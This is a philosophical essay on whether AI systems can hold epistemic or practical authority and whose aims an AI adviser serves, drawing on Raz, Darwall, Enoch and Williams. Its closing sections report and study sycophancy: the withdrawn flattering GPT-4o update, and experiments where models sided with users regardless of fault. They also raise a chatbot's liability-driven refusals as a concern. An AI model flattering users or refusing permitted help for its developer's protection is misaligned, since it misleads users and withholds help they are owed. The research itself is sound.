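Philosophers wrote most of these arguments with human experts in mind, but Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems can be theoretical authorities too. According to Bell's (2026) summary in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald notes that people already defer to some sources that aren't human experts, including sources that have no beliefs or don't testify. Hauswald therefore proposes an account of authority that doesn't require beliefs or testimony, and that AI systems can satisfy.

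Ferrario, Termine and Facchini disagree in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, and that AI systems lack both, however accurate their predictions are. But they think a person who has successfully made an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert and an authority.

Bell thinks that revising the concept of authority to include AI systems does little to settle when anyone should rely on them, and suggests answering such questions by treating the systems *as if* they were human witnesses. This seems right for the track-record argument, since the doctor's calculation gives the same result whether or not the system understands anything about skin. Whether it understands matters more for Constantin and Grundmann's argument, which requires an authority that has evaluated the layperson's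 own evidence. A system that only sorts photographs hasn't evaluated what the doctor learned by talking to the patient.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems may be authorities but argues that their outputs shouldn't replace a user's own reasons. He thinks the standard objections to pre-emption are stronger for AI. Users who know a system has an impressive record may assume it has already considered everything they know. Systems that choose what people read can entrench their mistakes without anyone noticing. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output gives up her reasons without getting new ones.

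Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn users of a mistake. This is truer of an image classifier than of a chatbot, which can express doubt and give reasons, though those reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Lange would have people defer to a recognised AI authority by default, and withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
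- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but in practice it is close to Constantin and Grundmann's. The last of the four triggers is nearly the same as their exception for ignored evidence, and when no trigger applies, the user defers.

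The two views differ more when authorities disagree. Suppose two systems, each right 90 per cent of the time and with independent errors, give the doctor opposite answers about an ordinary patient. The answers cancel out, so her best guide is her own opinion, which is right 70 per cent of the time and was too weak to overrule either system alone. If both verdicts replaced her reasons, she would have no basis for choosing between them. Lackey makes this objection to Zagzebski.

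But Lange's list doesn't include the doctor's own disagreement as a trigger unless she can point to something the system missed, even though her disagreement was a good reason to order another test in the mole example.

### Following without exclusion

Other critics reject pre-emption even for action, where Raz first proposed it. Himma (2024) argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that exclusionary reasons never achieve anything that ordinary weighing couldn't. Raz gave the example of Ann, who is exhausted and has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. She turns it down, whatever its merits, because she doesn't trust her judgement that evening. Raz thinks she has a reason not to act on the merits. Himma thinks one can describe her decision equally well as resting on the balance of first-order reasons. Presumably the risk of choosing badly when tired is one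 more reason to say no.

Hurd, in *Challenging Authority* (1991), goes further and argues that practical authority is incoherent. On this argument, a rational person acts on the balance of reasons as she sees it, but a command requires her to do something even if that balance is against it. Hurd concludes that if the law has any authority, it is theoretical. Legal rules would then be evidence of reasons people already have, like the forecaster's advice about the picnic.

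Hurd illustrates the law's apparent power to command with a driver who waits at a red light on an empty boulevard at two in the morning. If the light is only evidence that it would be dangerous to go, then a driver who can see that nobody is coming seems to have better evidence that it isn't. Many people will find this hard to accept, and Hurd admits that on her view legal obligation as traditionally understood is an illusion. Her view would also remove one of the main differences between a legislature and an AI system, since neither could create a duty just by issuing an instruction. On her view, people should pay more attention to whichever is the better guide to what they have reason to do.

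Quigley doesn't go as far as Hurd, since the habit of obeying the law that he describes is still meant to help people act on their reasons. Raz allowed people to disobey when an authority's mistake is clear enough to see without going through the arguments. Quigley replies that many mistakes fall between obvious and undetectable, and he calls these cases suspicious.

His example is the advice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, that face masks would be useful for medical staff but not for the general public. People with no medical training could see that this made little sense, and that a fear of shortages would explain it better. The inconsistency gave someone with a weak immune system good reason to think for herself about masks, but not good reason to distrust the agency about vaccines.

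Once something suspicious interrupts the habit, as roadworks make a commuter think about her route, any consideration can count, whereas an exclusionary reason would still rule some out. Quigley imagines an employee with a sensible policy of not considering whether to leave work early. While chatting about the policy over lunch, he happens to realise that he has nothing to do and that today would be an ideal day to go. He has now done the thinking that the policy was meant to save him. If the policy is exclusionary, he still has to stay because he wasn't supposed to act on such thoughts, a result Quigley calls bizarre.

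People with this habit may find too many cases suspicious, especially when the rule is inconvenient. Quigley suggests they could allow for bias by disobeying only when they are well over half sure, say 75 per cent. This works well in the mole example. When the doctor disagrees with the system about a patient she has known for years, she should be about 78 per cent confident that she is right, after allowing for its verdict, so she can overrule it. With an ordinary patient she should be only about 21 per cent confident. If she were right about some group of patients 92 per cent of the time, she would be about 56 per cent confident in a dispute and would follow the system. She would then get only two fewer correct answers in every 100 of those patients.

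The habit also depends on people noticing the warning signs. Inconsistency is one of the few they can spot without expertise, and someone using an AI system can check for it by asking the same question in different words.

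## Whether an AI recommendation can bind or only advise

A doctor who overrules a reliable AI system about a mole, for no good reason, makes a mistake about her patient. If the system was only advising her, she was unwise, but if it had practical authority over her, she disobeyed it and broke a duty, which somebody could hold against her even if the mole turned out to be harmless. Raz's main condition compares how well people would do by following someone with how well they would do by not following them. This could easily make it unwise to ignore a better judge, but it is harder to see how it could make it a breach of duty.

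### The financial expert

If Stephen Darwall, a philosopher at Yale, is right, an AI's better judgment doesn't make its recommendations binding. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) sets out his example. Darwall imagines that he has good reason to save for retirement, for his own sake and not because he owes it to anyone. He would save more sensibly if he followed a financial expert's instructions, and choosing for himself isn't important enough here to count against doing so. The case seems to meet Raz's conditions for authority. Yet the expert has no standing to demand that he buy the fund she picks. If he buys a boat instead, he is foolish, but he hasn't failed in a duty to obey her.

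Darwall stipulates that he would do better by treating her instructions as orders, not just by believing her advice. So Raz can't dismiss the case by saying she is merely worth listening to.

In Darwall's view, someone may be good to follow and still lack the standing to hold others accountable for obeying her. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, explain this standing with Darwall's example of a man standing on someone's foot. The other person can demand that he get off, as can a bystander speaking for the moral community, and he has to answer to them if he doesn't. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall agrees with Raz that a genuine order pre-empts the subject's other reasons, but thinks it does so only because the subject is accountable for complying. For Darwall, the benefits of treating someone as an authority are reasons of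 the wrong kind. They show that it would be good to follow her, but not that she has authority, just as the benefits of protecting a right might show that people should create the right, but not that anyone already has it.

In his 2010 reply, Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority but denied that she meets the normal justification thesis. Once she has named a fund and Darwall believes her, he knows which fund to buy as well as she does, so she is no longer the better judge of what he should do. McBride notes that this argument works only if Darwall can know that she is the expert, since otherwise he would have no reason to believe her. Raz concludes that an instruction doesn't meet the thesis if the only reason to think it correct is that it expresses an expert's view of what would be good to do. He contrasts this with instructions that coordinate people or that draw an exact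 line where reasoning yields only a vague one. For example, no expert could discover the precise age at which people become mature enough to drive, so lawmakers have to choose one.

This reply implies that, on Raz's own account, an AI system has only theoretical authority over a user who can simply believe what it tells her, however good its judgement is. That concedes a lot, because an AI system's advantage over its users is usually that it knows more or judges more accurately. The reply also creates a problem for his example of drug-safety law. A patient who learns from the law that a pill is dangerous knows this as well as the officials do, so to have practical authority over her the law must do more than inform her, for instance by setting how much risk is too much.

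The reply also doesn't cover every version of Darwall's case. Suppose the investor already knows which fund to buy, but spends the money on something else every month, and would stop if he treated the expert's monthly instruction as an order. She knows nothing that he doesn't, but he would still do better by obeying her because it would make him steadier. Even so, she doesn't seem entitled to his obedience. Raz could say that deciding for oneself matters more here, as he did about a cookery teacher whose student ignores an instruction. But Darwall answers that the teacher can't demand obedience even from a student who cares only about cooking as well as possible.

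Star and Delmas side with Raz. They imagine a man who hires a life coach to order him out of bed at seven. They think the orders bind him, although ignoring them would be imprudent, not morally blameworthy. They compare the coach with a stranger who has collected highly accurate information about a person and gives that person a potentially life-changing instruction. The stranger seems to have no authority. Darwall could say this is because nobody hired him, but Star and Delmas think Raz can explain it equally well by the person's lack of well-founded trust in the stranger.

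An AI system with access to someone's messages and bank records could closely resemble the stranger. Star and Delmas's explanation implies that it would gain authority over her once it had proved reliable. It seems more natural to call it a source she would be silly to ignore. If so, the coach's contract matters for reasons beyond trust.

### An adviser who is never wrong

In a 2007 article, Himma argues that being smarter gives nobody a right to command. He imagines someone who always knows what morality requires and always tells people to do exactly that. Everyone ought to do what she says, but only because morality requires it, and they would have had the same duty if she had said nothing. If perfect judgement can't create a duty to obey, then the merely better judgement that Raz's condition requires can't create one either.

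Raz points out that an authority changes what people ought to do when it solves a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on. Himma accepts this but says that driving on the wrong side is wrong because it endangers people who are following the rule, not because it disobeys whoever made the rule.

The example of the perfect adviser covers only what morality already requires. Raz also claims that a legitimate authority can create a duty to do something a person previously only had good reason to do, such as saving for retirement. His condition doesn't explain how, because it shows only that the saver has a reason to follow the expert, perhaps a very strong one. As Heuer pointed out, strength doesn't distinguish obligations from other reasons.

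Himma also asks to whom people owe obedience. A 16-year-old who steals from a neighbour wrongs the neighbour, but in ordinary circumstances only her parents may punish her. Himma explains this by saying that she owes her parents obedience. He thinks a state likewise may punish people for breaking its laws only if they owe it obedience, and that they don't owe it obedience just because it is right about what they should do. He adds that if Raz's condition were enough, a state that rightly banned parking in front of fire hydrants could enforce the ban with the death penalty.

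The hydrant example is the weaker part of the argument, because Raz treats the right to use force as separate from authority. He says someone may be justified in locking up people with dangerous diseases without having authority over them. Conversely, authority to ban parking presumably needn't include a right to kill. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) answers Himma's related charge that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may regulate. It argues that Raz does set some, though "reluctantly and equivocally". Neither reply explains how good judgement creates a duty.

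### Being fit for a post

Raz considered a version of this worry, which he called the qualification objection. Meeting his conditions might show that somebody is fit to have authority without showing that they have it. For example, the best applicant for a head teacher's job can't require the staff to follow her timetable until the school appoints her.

Raz's view of governments gives a partial answer. A government can do much of its work only if people already obey it. A group of retired judges might write better traffic laws than parliament, but no driver would do better by following their laws while everyone else followed parliament's. Star and Delmas quote Raz as saying there is a strong case that a political authority can't be legitimate unless it also has authority in fact.

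This explains why the judges lack authority, but it doesn't fully explain why parliament's success in getting people to obey gives it a right to their obedience. It also doesn't help with tasks that don't depend on what other people do. Several AI systems may give a patient better advice about her medicines than she could work out alone, and none of them needs to be generally obeyed to be useful to her. If giving better advice were enough for authority, she would owe obedience to all of them, even when they disagreed. Raz can avoid this by repeating what he said about the financial expert, that such advisers have only theoretical authority, but he would then be agreeing with his critics that the systems only advise her.

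### How a command triggers a duty

In *Authority and reason-giving* (2014), which also appears in Hebrew as *סמכות ומתן-טעמים*, the philosopher David Enoch asks how anyone's words could create a reason at all. A companion paper, *Reason-Giving and the Law*, distinguishes three ways to give someone a reason. The first is to point out a reason that already exists, as when a friend mentions that insulting a colleague would spoil the atmosphere at work. The second, which Enoch calls triggering, relies on a more general reason the person already has. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives shoppers a new reason to buy less of it, but only because they already had a reason to save money. The third is to ask for something. Someone who asks a friend to read a draft seems to give her a reason just by asking.

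Enoch argues that the third way is a special case of triggering. The friend must already have had a reason to read the draft *if he asked her to*. Otherwise it would be a mystery why asking gives her a reason when telling her that the draft is really good does not. He considers one alternative, that having a reason simply consists in being asked. A believer might say this about God's commands and moral obligation, but it isn't plausible for requests from colleagues.

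Requests and commands are special because of the speaker's intentions. A person who issues a command intends to give someone a duty and communicates that intention. She also intends him to recognise it and to act partly because he does. Her command is only an attempt to give him a duty, and it succeeds if he already had a duty, within some limits, to do what she tells him.

Enoch shows why the last requirement matters with the example of a cruel tyrant's son, who gives orders although he has no right to, even under his father's rules. If people ignore the son, he gets upset, which upsets his father, and innocent people die. Everyone therefore has a duty to do what the son says, but only because they have a duty to prevent the deaths. They had no standing duty to obey him. He has manipulated the circumstances, as the grocer did, and has no authority.

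Enoch's account leaves open where the standing duty comes from. Raz could say that it exists because the subject does better by following the authority, and Darwall could say that it requires a relationship of accountability. Enoch doesn't think that people must owe obedience *to* an authority for it to be legitimate, and he tries to explain away the common belief that authorities have a right to rule. Raz says that people owe a legitimate authority a duty of obedience, but Enoch thinks his own view fits the spirit of Raz's theory better. Either way, Enoch's account is useful for asking whether an AI system can intend to give anyone a duty, and whether its users already had a duty to do what it tells them.

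### Alarm clocks, speed limiters and wills

Raz compares authorities with technical devices such as alarm clocks and speed limiters, which, like the sailor's compass, help people do what they already have reason to do. But he concedes an important difference, which is that only authority subjects one person's will to another's. An alarm clock has no will. Raz describes the problem he wants to solve as justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another".

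If an AI system has no will, following it is like using an alarm clock. Nobody is ruling the user, so Wolff would have much less to object to, but nobody has commanded her to do anything either. Enoch's account requires an intention to give her a duty, and a system without intentions can't have that intention. Adams's *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* similarly holds that someone who issues a command demands deference and signals that the demand is justified. Darwall imagines an alarm clock with a recorded voice that shouts "You must get out of bed now!" A sleeper who ignores it has disobeyed no one, even though it produces the words of a command.

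Star and Delmas suggest that even this alarm clock might have practical authority, because they use the term for any authority about what to do, as opposed to what to believe. But they don't think a sleeper would be morally to blame for ignoring it. An AI system with good judgement could have authority in their sense, but it couldn't give anyone the kind of duty that a traffic officer gives a driver.

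If a system does have a will, it can command people, perhaps to carry out plans of its own. A person who obeys it then subjects her will to another's, which needs as much justification as obeying a human would. If Darwall and Himma are right, the system's superior judgement doesn't provide that justification. For the system to have authority over her, she would have to be accountable to it, and on Darwall's view both sides of such a relationship must regard each other as free and rational. People could therefore wrong a system that could demand their obedience.

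The first half of the dilemma is only partly reassuring, because people can impose their will on others through a device that has none. A driver who fits a speed limiter to his own car is subject to nobody, but if his employer fits the same limiter to his van, he is subject to his employer. So even when an AI system has no will, it still matters whether someone is requiring people to follow it.

### Who holds the authority when a system speaks

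A patient asks a chatbot how many painkillers she can take with her blood-pressure tablets, and it answers, "Do not take more than two." This is phrased as an order, but it is only a warning about a danger that already existed. She may be very foolish to ignore it, but she has no duty to the chatbot to comply. The company that offers the chatbot and the company that developed it may both owe her a duty of care over its answers, but that doesn't give either of them authority over her.

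Now suppose a nurse sees the same limit on a screen, and her hospital requires nurses to follow the doses that the system calculates. She has a duty to keep to the limit, unless the dose is obviously dangerous. That duty comes from the hospital's rule, not from the system's accuracy, which may be the same in both cases. The system's accuracy may be a good reason for the hospital to make the rule.

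The same is true of a scheduling system that an employer tells staff to follow. When it assigns a shop assistant a Saturday shift, she acquires a duty to work it. In Enoch's terms, the employer has given her a duty to work whatever shifts the system assigns, and the system triggers that duty. The authority belongs to the employer, and a manager who tells her that "the system decided" leaves out his own decision to let it. The employer can't pass on more authority than he has, so if the system gives her a shift that her contract rules out, she has no more duty to work it than if her manager had asked her in person.

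The software company could also change her duties overnight, with an update that makes the system give less weight to weekends. But it would do so in the way that the grocer changes shoppers' reasons, so the company has power over her working life without having authority over her. A company that both develops the system and employs the staff, as a delivery platform might, has authority as their employer.

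A traffic signal is the clearest case, since nobody thinks a lamp has a will. The law requires drivers to stop when the light turns red. The authority belongs to the lawmakers and, within the limits they set, to the body that operates the signals, but not to the lamp or its manufacturer. If an AI system timed the lights, drivers would still have the same duty to the same people. That duty doesn't depend much on how well the system times the lights, because most of the benefit comes from everyone obeying the same ones.

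A navigation app might direct the driver to turn left at the same junction. Even if the app has compared thousands of routes and the signal is an old one that just changes every 40 seconds, she can ignore the app but has to obey the signal. She can learn very little about which device she has a duty to follow by comparing how well they judge.

### What the system is trained to optimise

If the authority belongs to an employer or government agency, that body has to meet Raz's conditions. Cyr, in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies them to automated government decisions. He accepts the normal justification thesis for the sake of argument and finds several problems with the dependence thesis, which says directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the subject.

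Some of these are mistakes about the rules or the facts. Programmers may code the wrong rule, or the system may learn from biased or incomplete data. For example, a government may have data on people who used public assistance but not on those who paid for similar help through private insurance. The system may then treat a coincidence in the data as a cause. Cyr adds that errors like these can build up over time, because officials are supposed to treat like cases alike and feel pressure to conform.

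A system can also work exactly as its developers intended and still fail, which is why Cyr asks what it is trained to optimise. Imagine that a jobcentre makes 100 unemployed people take whichever training course an AI system picks. They have reason to want work that lasts. Lasting work is slow to measure, so the developers trained the system on a proxy, whether people stop claiming benefits within three months. Its results might look like this:

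| | People | In lasting work if they choose their own course | In lasting work if they follow the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parents of young children** | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| **Everyone else** | 70 | 25 | 44 |
| **Total** | 100 | 40 | 50 |

The system does better overall but worse for the parents, because it sends them into night-shift jobs they soon have to leave. Once someone can know this, the jobcentre loses its authority under the smallest-class rule to impose the system's choices on the parents.

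The other 70 do better by following the system. Whether its choices rest on their reasons depends on why the jobcentre accepted the proxy. If it had good evidence that people like them tend to keep jobs they find quickly, the proxy is a rough way of acting on their reasons, just as the arbitrator's nine o'clock limit was a rough way of protecting a neighbour's working hours. But if the jobcentre only wanted to cut its costs, the system helps them by luck. Saving public money may be among a claimant's reasons as a citizen, but somebody still has to weigh it against her need for lasting work, which a system trained only to end claims quickly doesn't do.

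Kirby reads the dependence thesis as requiring the authority itself to try to weigh the subject's reasons. A system with no will doesn't try to do anything, so people have to do the weighing when they choose its objective. Those people may work for the developer, which has no authority over the claimants. The jobcentre has that authority but may never have asked what the objective was.

Cyr anticipates the defence that nobody should have to examine the reasons behind an authority's directives, and answers that procedural fairness may still require an explanation. Raz's account supports him, because a directive replaces only the reasons that the authority was meant to take into account. A claimant needn't argue about every course the system picks, but if the jobcentre can't tell her what the system optimises, it can't show that her reasons were taken into account.

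## Whose standard counts: objective reasons or a person's own aims

The jobcentre's system failed the parents by either standard, since lasting work was both good for them and what they wanted. It is harder to say whether an adviser serves someone who doesn't want what would be good for him. The normal justification thesis requires that a subject conform better to the reasons that apply to him, and philosophers disagree about which reasons those are.

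### Reasons as facts

Raz holds that reasons are facts. In *Reason, Reasons & Normativity*, he explains that facts are reasons because they are "part of the case for a certain response", which may be a belief, an action or an emotion. For example, the fact that someone is hungry is a reason for her to eat. Kirby adds that on Raz's view all reasons for action ultimately derive from what is valuable. People should keep their promises, for instance, because promising gives them more control over their lives, and that control is valuable.

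An objective reason doesn't depend on what the person believes or wants. A man with a serious infection has a reason to take antibiotics even if he has never heard of bacteria or can't be bothered to get treatment. People can therefore lack goals they should have, and an authority can serve them by steering them towards those goals.

This doesn't give everybody the same reasons. As Kirby explains, Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable for them by committing to projects and relationships. A woman who has spent 20 years mountaineering may have a good reason to attempt a summit when a tourist has none. But her commitment can't make just anything worth doing, and presumably some risks are too great to take for any summit.

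### Reasons from motives

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended the main alternative in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a motive they already have, or one they could reach by reasoning from their existing motives. Williams counts desires, loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects as motives, and they needn't be selfish.

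On his view, people's reasons can differ from what they feel like doing. In his best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong, because drinking petrol wouldn't get him what he wants. People can also gain or lose a desire by imagining more vividly what satisfying it would be like.

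Williams denies that anyone has a reason that no such reasoning could reach. He takes the case of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family may say that there is a reason for him to enlist, whatever he wants, and Williams calls this an external reason. His argument against external reasons goes roughly as follows:

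1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist because of it.
2. He could do that only if he came to be moved by it, for example by coming to believe that family tradition is a reason.
3. For the family to be right, he would have to acquire this new motive by reasoning correctly, and not just because they wore him down.
4. But reasoning has to start from motives he already has, and none of those leads to the army.

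The third step is the questionable one. Raz could say that Owen would be reasoning correctly if he came to see a value that was there all along, even if nothing he previously cared about led him to it. Williams would then ask what makes this correct reasoning rather than a conversion, and neither side can easily persuade the other.

Moral cases favour Raz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) gives the example of Hitler, who presumably had a reason not to order genocide even if refraining would have served none of his desires. If reasons depended on desires, a law against murder might have no authority over a contented murderer, since the law wouldn't help him act on any reason he has. Williams's view is more attractive when the only life at stake is the person's own, as in Owen's case.

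Later philosophers have tried to keep the link between reasons and motives while correcting for more kinds of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some tie a person's reasons to what she would want if she had full information, and Richard Brandt tied them to what she would want after "cognitive psychotherapy". Michael Smith thinks that fully informed people who resolved the conflicts among their desires would all end up wanting the same things. Richard Joyce replies that what they ended up wanting would depend on the desires they started with. If Joyce is right, an adviser that serves people's fully informed aims may have to help one person do what it would talk another out of.

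### A climber and a saver

An adviser could therefore try to serve a person's objective reasons, the aims she would have if well informed, or her current aims, or could simply seek her approval. Two cases show how these standards differ.

A mountaineer asks an AI system about a climbing route. She knows that one in ten climbers dies on it. She wants to reach the summit more than she wants a long life, and nothing she could learn would change that. Suppose she is mistaken, because no summit is worth such a risk. The system tells her to give up the climb.

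A man of 40 who has never saved any money asks the same system about holidays. He doesn't care how he will live at 75, mostly because he has never thought about it. A week with his uncle, who can't afford to heat his flat, would make him care a great deal. The system tells him to put a tenth of his pay into a pension.

Suppose the system had instead told the climber to train for another month, because she isn't fit enough yet to have her best chance of reaching the top and getting down again. That would help her do what she wants. It wouldn't serve her objective reasons, because the route would still be far too dangerous after a month's training. It also wouldn't please her, because she was hoping to hear that she was ready.

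| What the adviser serves | Saver told to start a pension | Climber told to give up | Climber told to train first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective reasons** | Serves him | Serves her | Fails her |
| **Well-informed aims** | Serves him | Fails her | Serves her |
| **Present aims** | Fails him | Fails her | Serves her |
| **Expressed approval** | Fails him | Fails her | Fails her |

An adviser who wanted only approval would have told the climber that she looked ready and the saver that he had earned a holiday.

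On Raz's reading of "reasons", the system's instruction to give up passes the normal justification thesis, even though the climber understands the mountain as well as the system does and will never agree with it about what the summit is worth. Raz can still deny that the system has authority over her, because the independence condition may leave this decision to her, but then only that condition protects her. If "reasons" meant her well-informed aims, the instruction would fail the normal justification thesis itself.

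Raz and Williams can agree about the saver, since thinking clearly about old age would make him want to save. They would disagree about a man who spent the week with his uncle, understood exactly what was coming, and still didn't care. On Raz's view this man has a strong reason to save, but on Williams's he has none. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) reports that for Williams a person has reason to give the distant future equal weight only if he already has a prudent psychology.

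Williams warns that such people are rarer than they appear. When we say that a man has a reason to take the medicine he needs, though he denies any interest in his health, we may be assuming that "at some level he must want to be well". This assumption is often sensible, but it is dangerous for an adviser to make it freely, because the adviser can then claim to serve people's aims while ignoring everything they say.

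The best check is to give the person the facts and see what he then wants. An AI system could show the saver his uncle's budget and ask again. If he still wants the holiday after taking that in, that is some evidence that his informed aims don't include a pension. For decisions that mainly affect the person who makes them, well-informed aims therefore seem a better working standard than objective reasons. Advisers can be wrong about what is worth wanting, and this standard gives the person a chance to correct them.

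### A state that knows what is good for its citizens

Governments can't wait until every citizen is persuaded. If a government makes pension saving compulsory, even the man who understood his uncle's situation and didn't care has to save. Raz accepts this because he is a perfectionist, which in political philosophy means someone who thinks the state may promote good ways of living, including ones that some citizens reject.

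Kirby's dilemma becomes difficult here. If authority requires the subject's belief, Raz's state has no authority over people who reject its idea of the good. If authority doesn't require belief, those people aren't self-reliant. Raz wrote that Nazis and religious extremists are "the people we need a government to control", so he can hardly let them opt out by disagreeing.

Kirby considers several replies Raz could make and rejects them all. One is to require only that citizens *could* come to see, if they looked into it, that the authority was legitimate. Kirby objects that sustained inquiry has not ended disagreement over abortion, animal rights or religion, and has sometimes entrenched it. And if inquiry did bring everyone to agree, no one would need a special argument for ruling people who disagree.

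Raz also writes that people of normal capacities can "in principle" understand any justified principle. Kirby tests this on two American philosophers, John Rawls, who defended redistribution, and Robert Nozick, who attacked it. Suppose Nozick was right, and Rawls studied the question carefully but still couldn't see it. Perhaps Rawls could have seen it if he had held different beliefs, but Kirby replies that his dog could have seen it too, if the dog had been a libertarian philosopher. The comparison is a little unfair to Raz, since Rawls could at least follow the arguments. Still, it isn't obvious why an ability Rawls could never use successfully on this question should make him subject to someone's authority.

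The most interesting way to avoid this problem is to separate authority from force. The state would have authority only over citizens who accept it, but could still use force against the rest, as a private person may sometimes force someone to stop harming others. Kirby finds some support for this in *The Morality of Freedom*. The drawback is that the state could restrain people who reject its authority but couldn't punish them for breaking the law, because the law never bound them.

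Raz could instead drop the requirement of belief. Kirby thinks there may be a principled way to do this, since Raz says people value their judgement for its purpose of getting things right. But Raz would then have to admit that authority, on his account, can rule rational people as well as irrational ones against their own judgement.

Williams's view of reasons would make the dilemma much less severe. If all of a citizen's reasons were ones he could reach from his own motives, he could in principle work out for himself why an authority was worth following. But the state could then promote only what each citizen would come to want, which is less than a perfectionist wants it to promote.

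Liberal critics object that people who disagree with the state about the good may be reasonable. Coyne (2021), in *Liberal Theories of Political Authority*, argues that liberals are committed to letting citizens act on their moral reasons *as they understand them*, while authority requires citizens to set some of those reasons aside. He concludes that neither Raz's theory nor any of its main rivals resolves this conflict, and that liberals may have to accept that their states lack legitimate authority.

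Raz would answer that holding a belief is not in itself a reason for anything. If the saver believes that old age doesn't matter, what counts is whether he is right. This is a good answer if the government's beliefs about the good are true. But people in actual governments disagree about the good as much as everyone else does, and they all think they are right. A citizen who knows this has a reason to resist perfectionist authority even if she agrees with Raz that there are objective facts about how to live.

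### What developers say their systems serve

AI companies face a similar problem, since people of every religion and political persuasion may use the same chatbot. Anthropic gives its fullest answer in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), the document it uses to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* draws on all of the standards except approval.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to attend to both a user's immediate desires and the final goals behind them. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it notices. Claude should also respect the user's right to make decisions about her own life, and give weight to her long-term flourishing. They say that being helpful does not mean "pleasing the user". Their rule about dependence comes closest to the standard of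 informed aims, because it allows only those forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection".

It is harder to say whether flourishing is an objective standard or depends on a person's own aims. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about it without imposing its own idea of what is good for different people, and to draw instead on humanity's accumulated wisdom, which they take to condemn flattery, manipulation and moralising. Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, told the news site Axios that there is "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures" (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). Such shared ethics may well be enough to rule out lying to the climber about her fitness, but it doesn't settle whether to try to talk her out of going, because people who all dislike manipulation and paternalism still disagree about how much a summit is worth.

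OpenAI puts more emphasis on the user's own decisions. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of its rules for model behaviour, the company says that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" by working to understand their goals, clarifying assumptions and giving critical feedback. The word "best" can cover more than the user's present aims. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update to these rules clarified what a model should do when a user's question rests on a false premise. If the man with the petrol asked how much tonic to add, his question would rest on such a premise, and a model that simply told him would fulfil his request without serving his aim.

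Both companies also have aims that aren't the user's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes among the company's goals protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. A chatbot that refused to discuss a dangerous route because a death might embarrass the company would be acting on OpenAI's reasons, even if refusing was also good for the climber. Askell and colleagues criticise advice driven by fear of liability, but they also let businesses that build products on Claude restrict what it talks about. In their example, an airline can tell it not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. This does little harm when customers can easily check the weather themselves, but it would matter more if a pension provider stopped Claude from discussing cheaper pensions.

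### When people prefer the worse adviser

A company's statement of what its system should serve doesn't show that the system serves it. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their answers, and those ratings measure how much people approve of the answers.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because the model had started to flatter people and agree with almost anything. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback from users.

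Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how much approval can mislead people. They first gave 11 leading models requests for personal advice, and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts whose writers the strangers had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

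The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering version of a chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering version were afterward more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

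This doesn't prove that the flattered participants had judged their quarrels wrongly, since some of them may have been in the right. But *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related study by several of the same researchers, makes it hard to believe that this explains the flattery. The researchers described moral conflicts to models from each party's point of view in turn. In 48 per cent of cases, both the person at fault and the person he had wronged got the answer that they weren't in the wrong. An adviser whose verdict depends on who is asking can't be helping both parties see what they have reason to do.

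Newer models may flatter less than those of 2025. The finding about people is likely to last longer, because it gives any company that competes for users a motive to build the adviser they rate highly. Participants were also more inclined to return to the flattering adviser, which undermines the defence that approval is a good standard because people will notice when an adviser serves them badly and go elsewhere.

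### Beyond preferences

Replacing approval with a better measure of what people want would help, but some researchers think that wants are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies human preferences. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out the values behind it. It also assumes that people can always compare their values, but someone choosing between a risky expedition and a year with her children may think that neither is better and that they aren't equally good.

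They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Lowe and colleagues (2025) extend this by arguing for richer models of value that can tell a lasting value from a passing preference, and that apply to institutions as well as AI systems.

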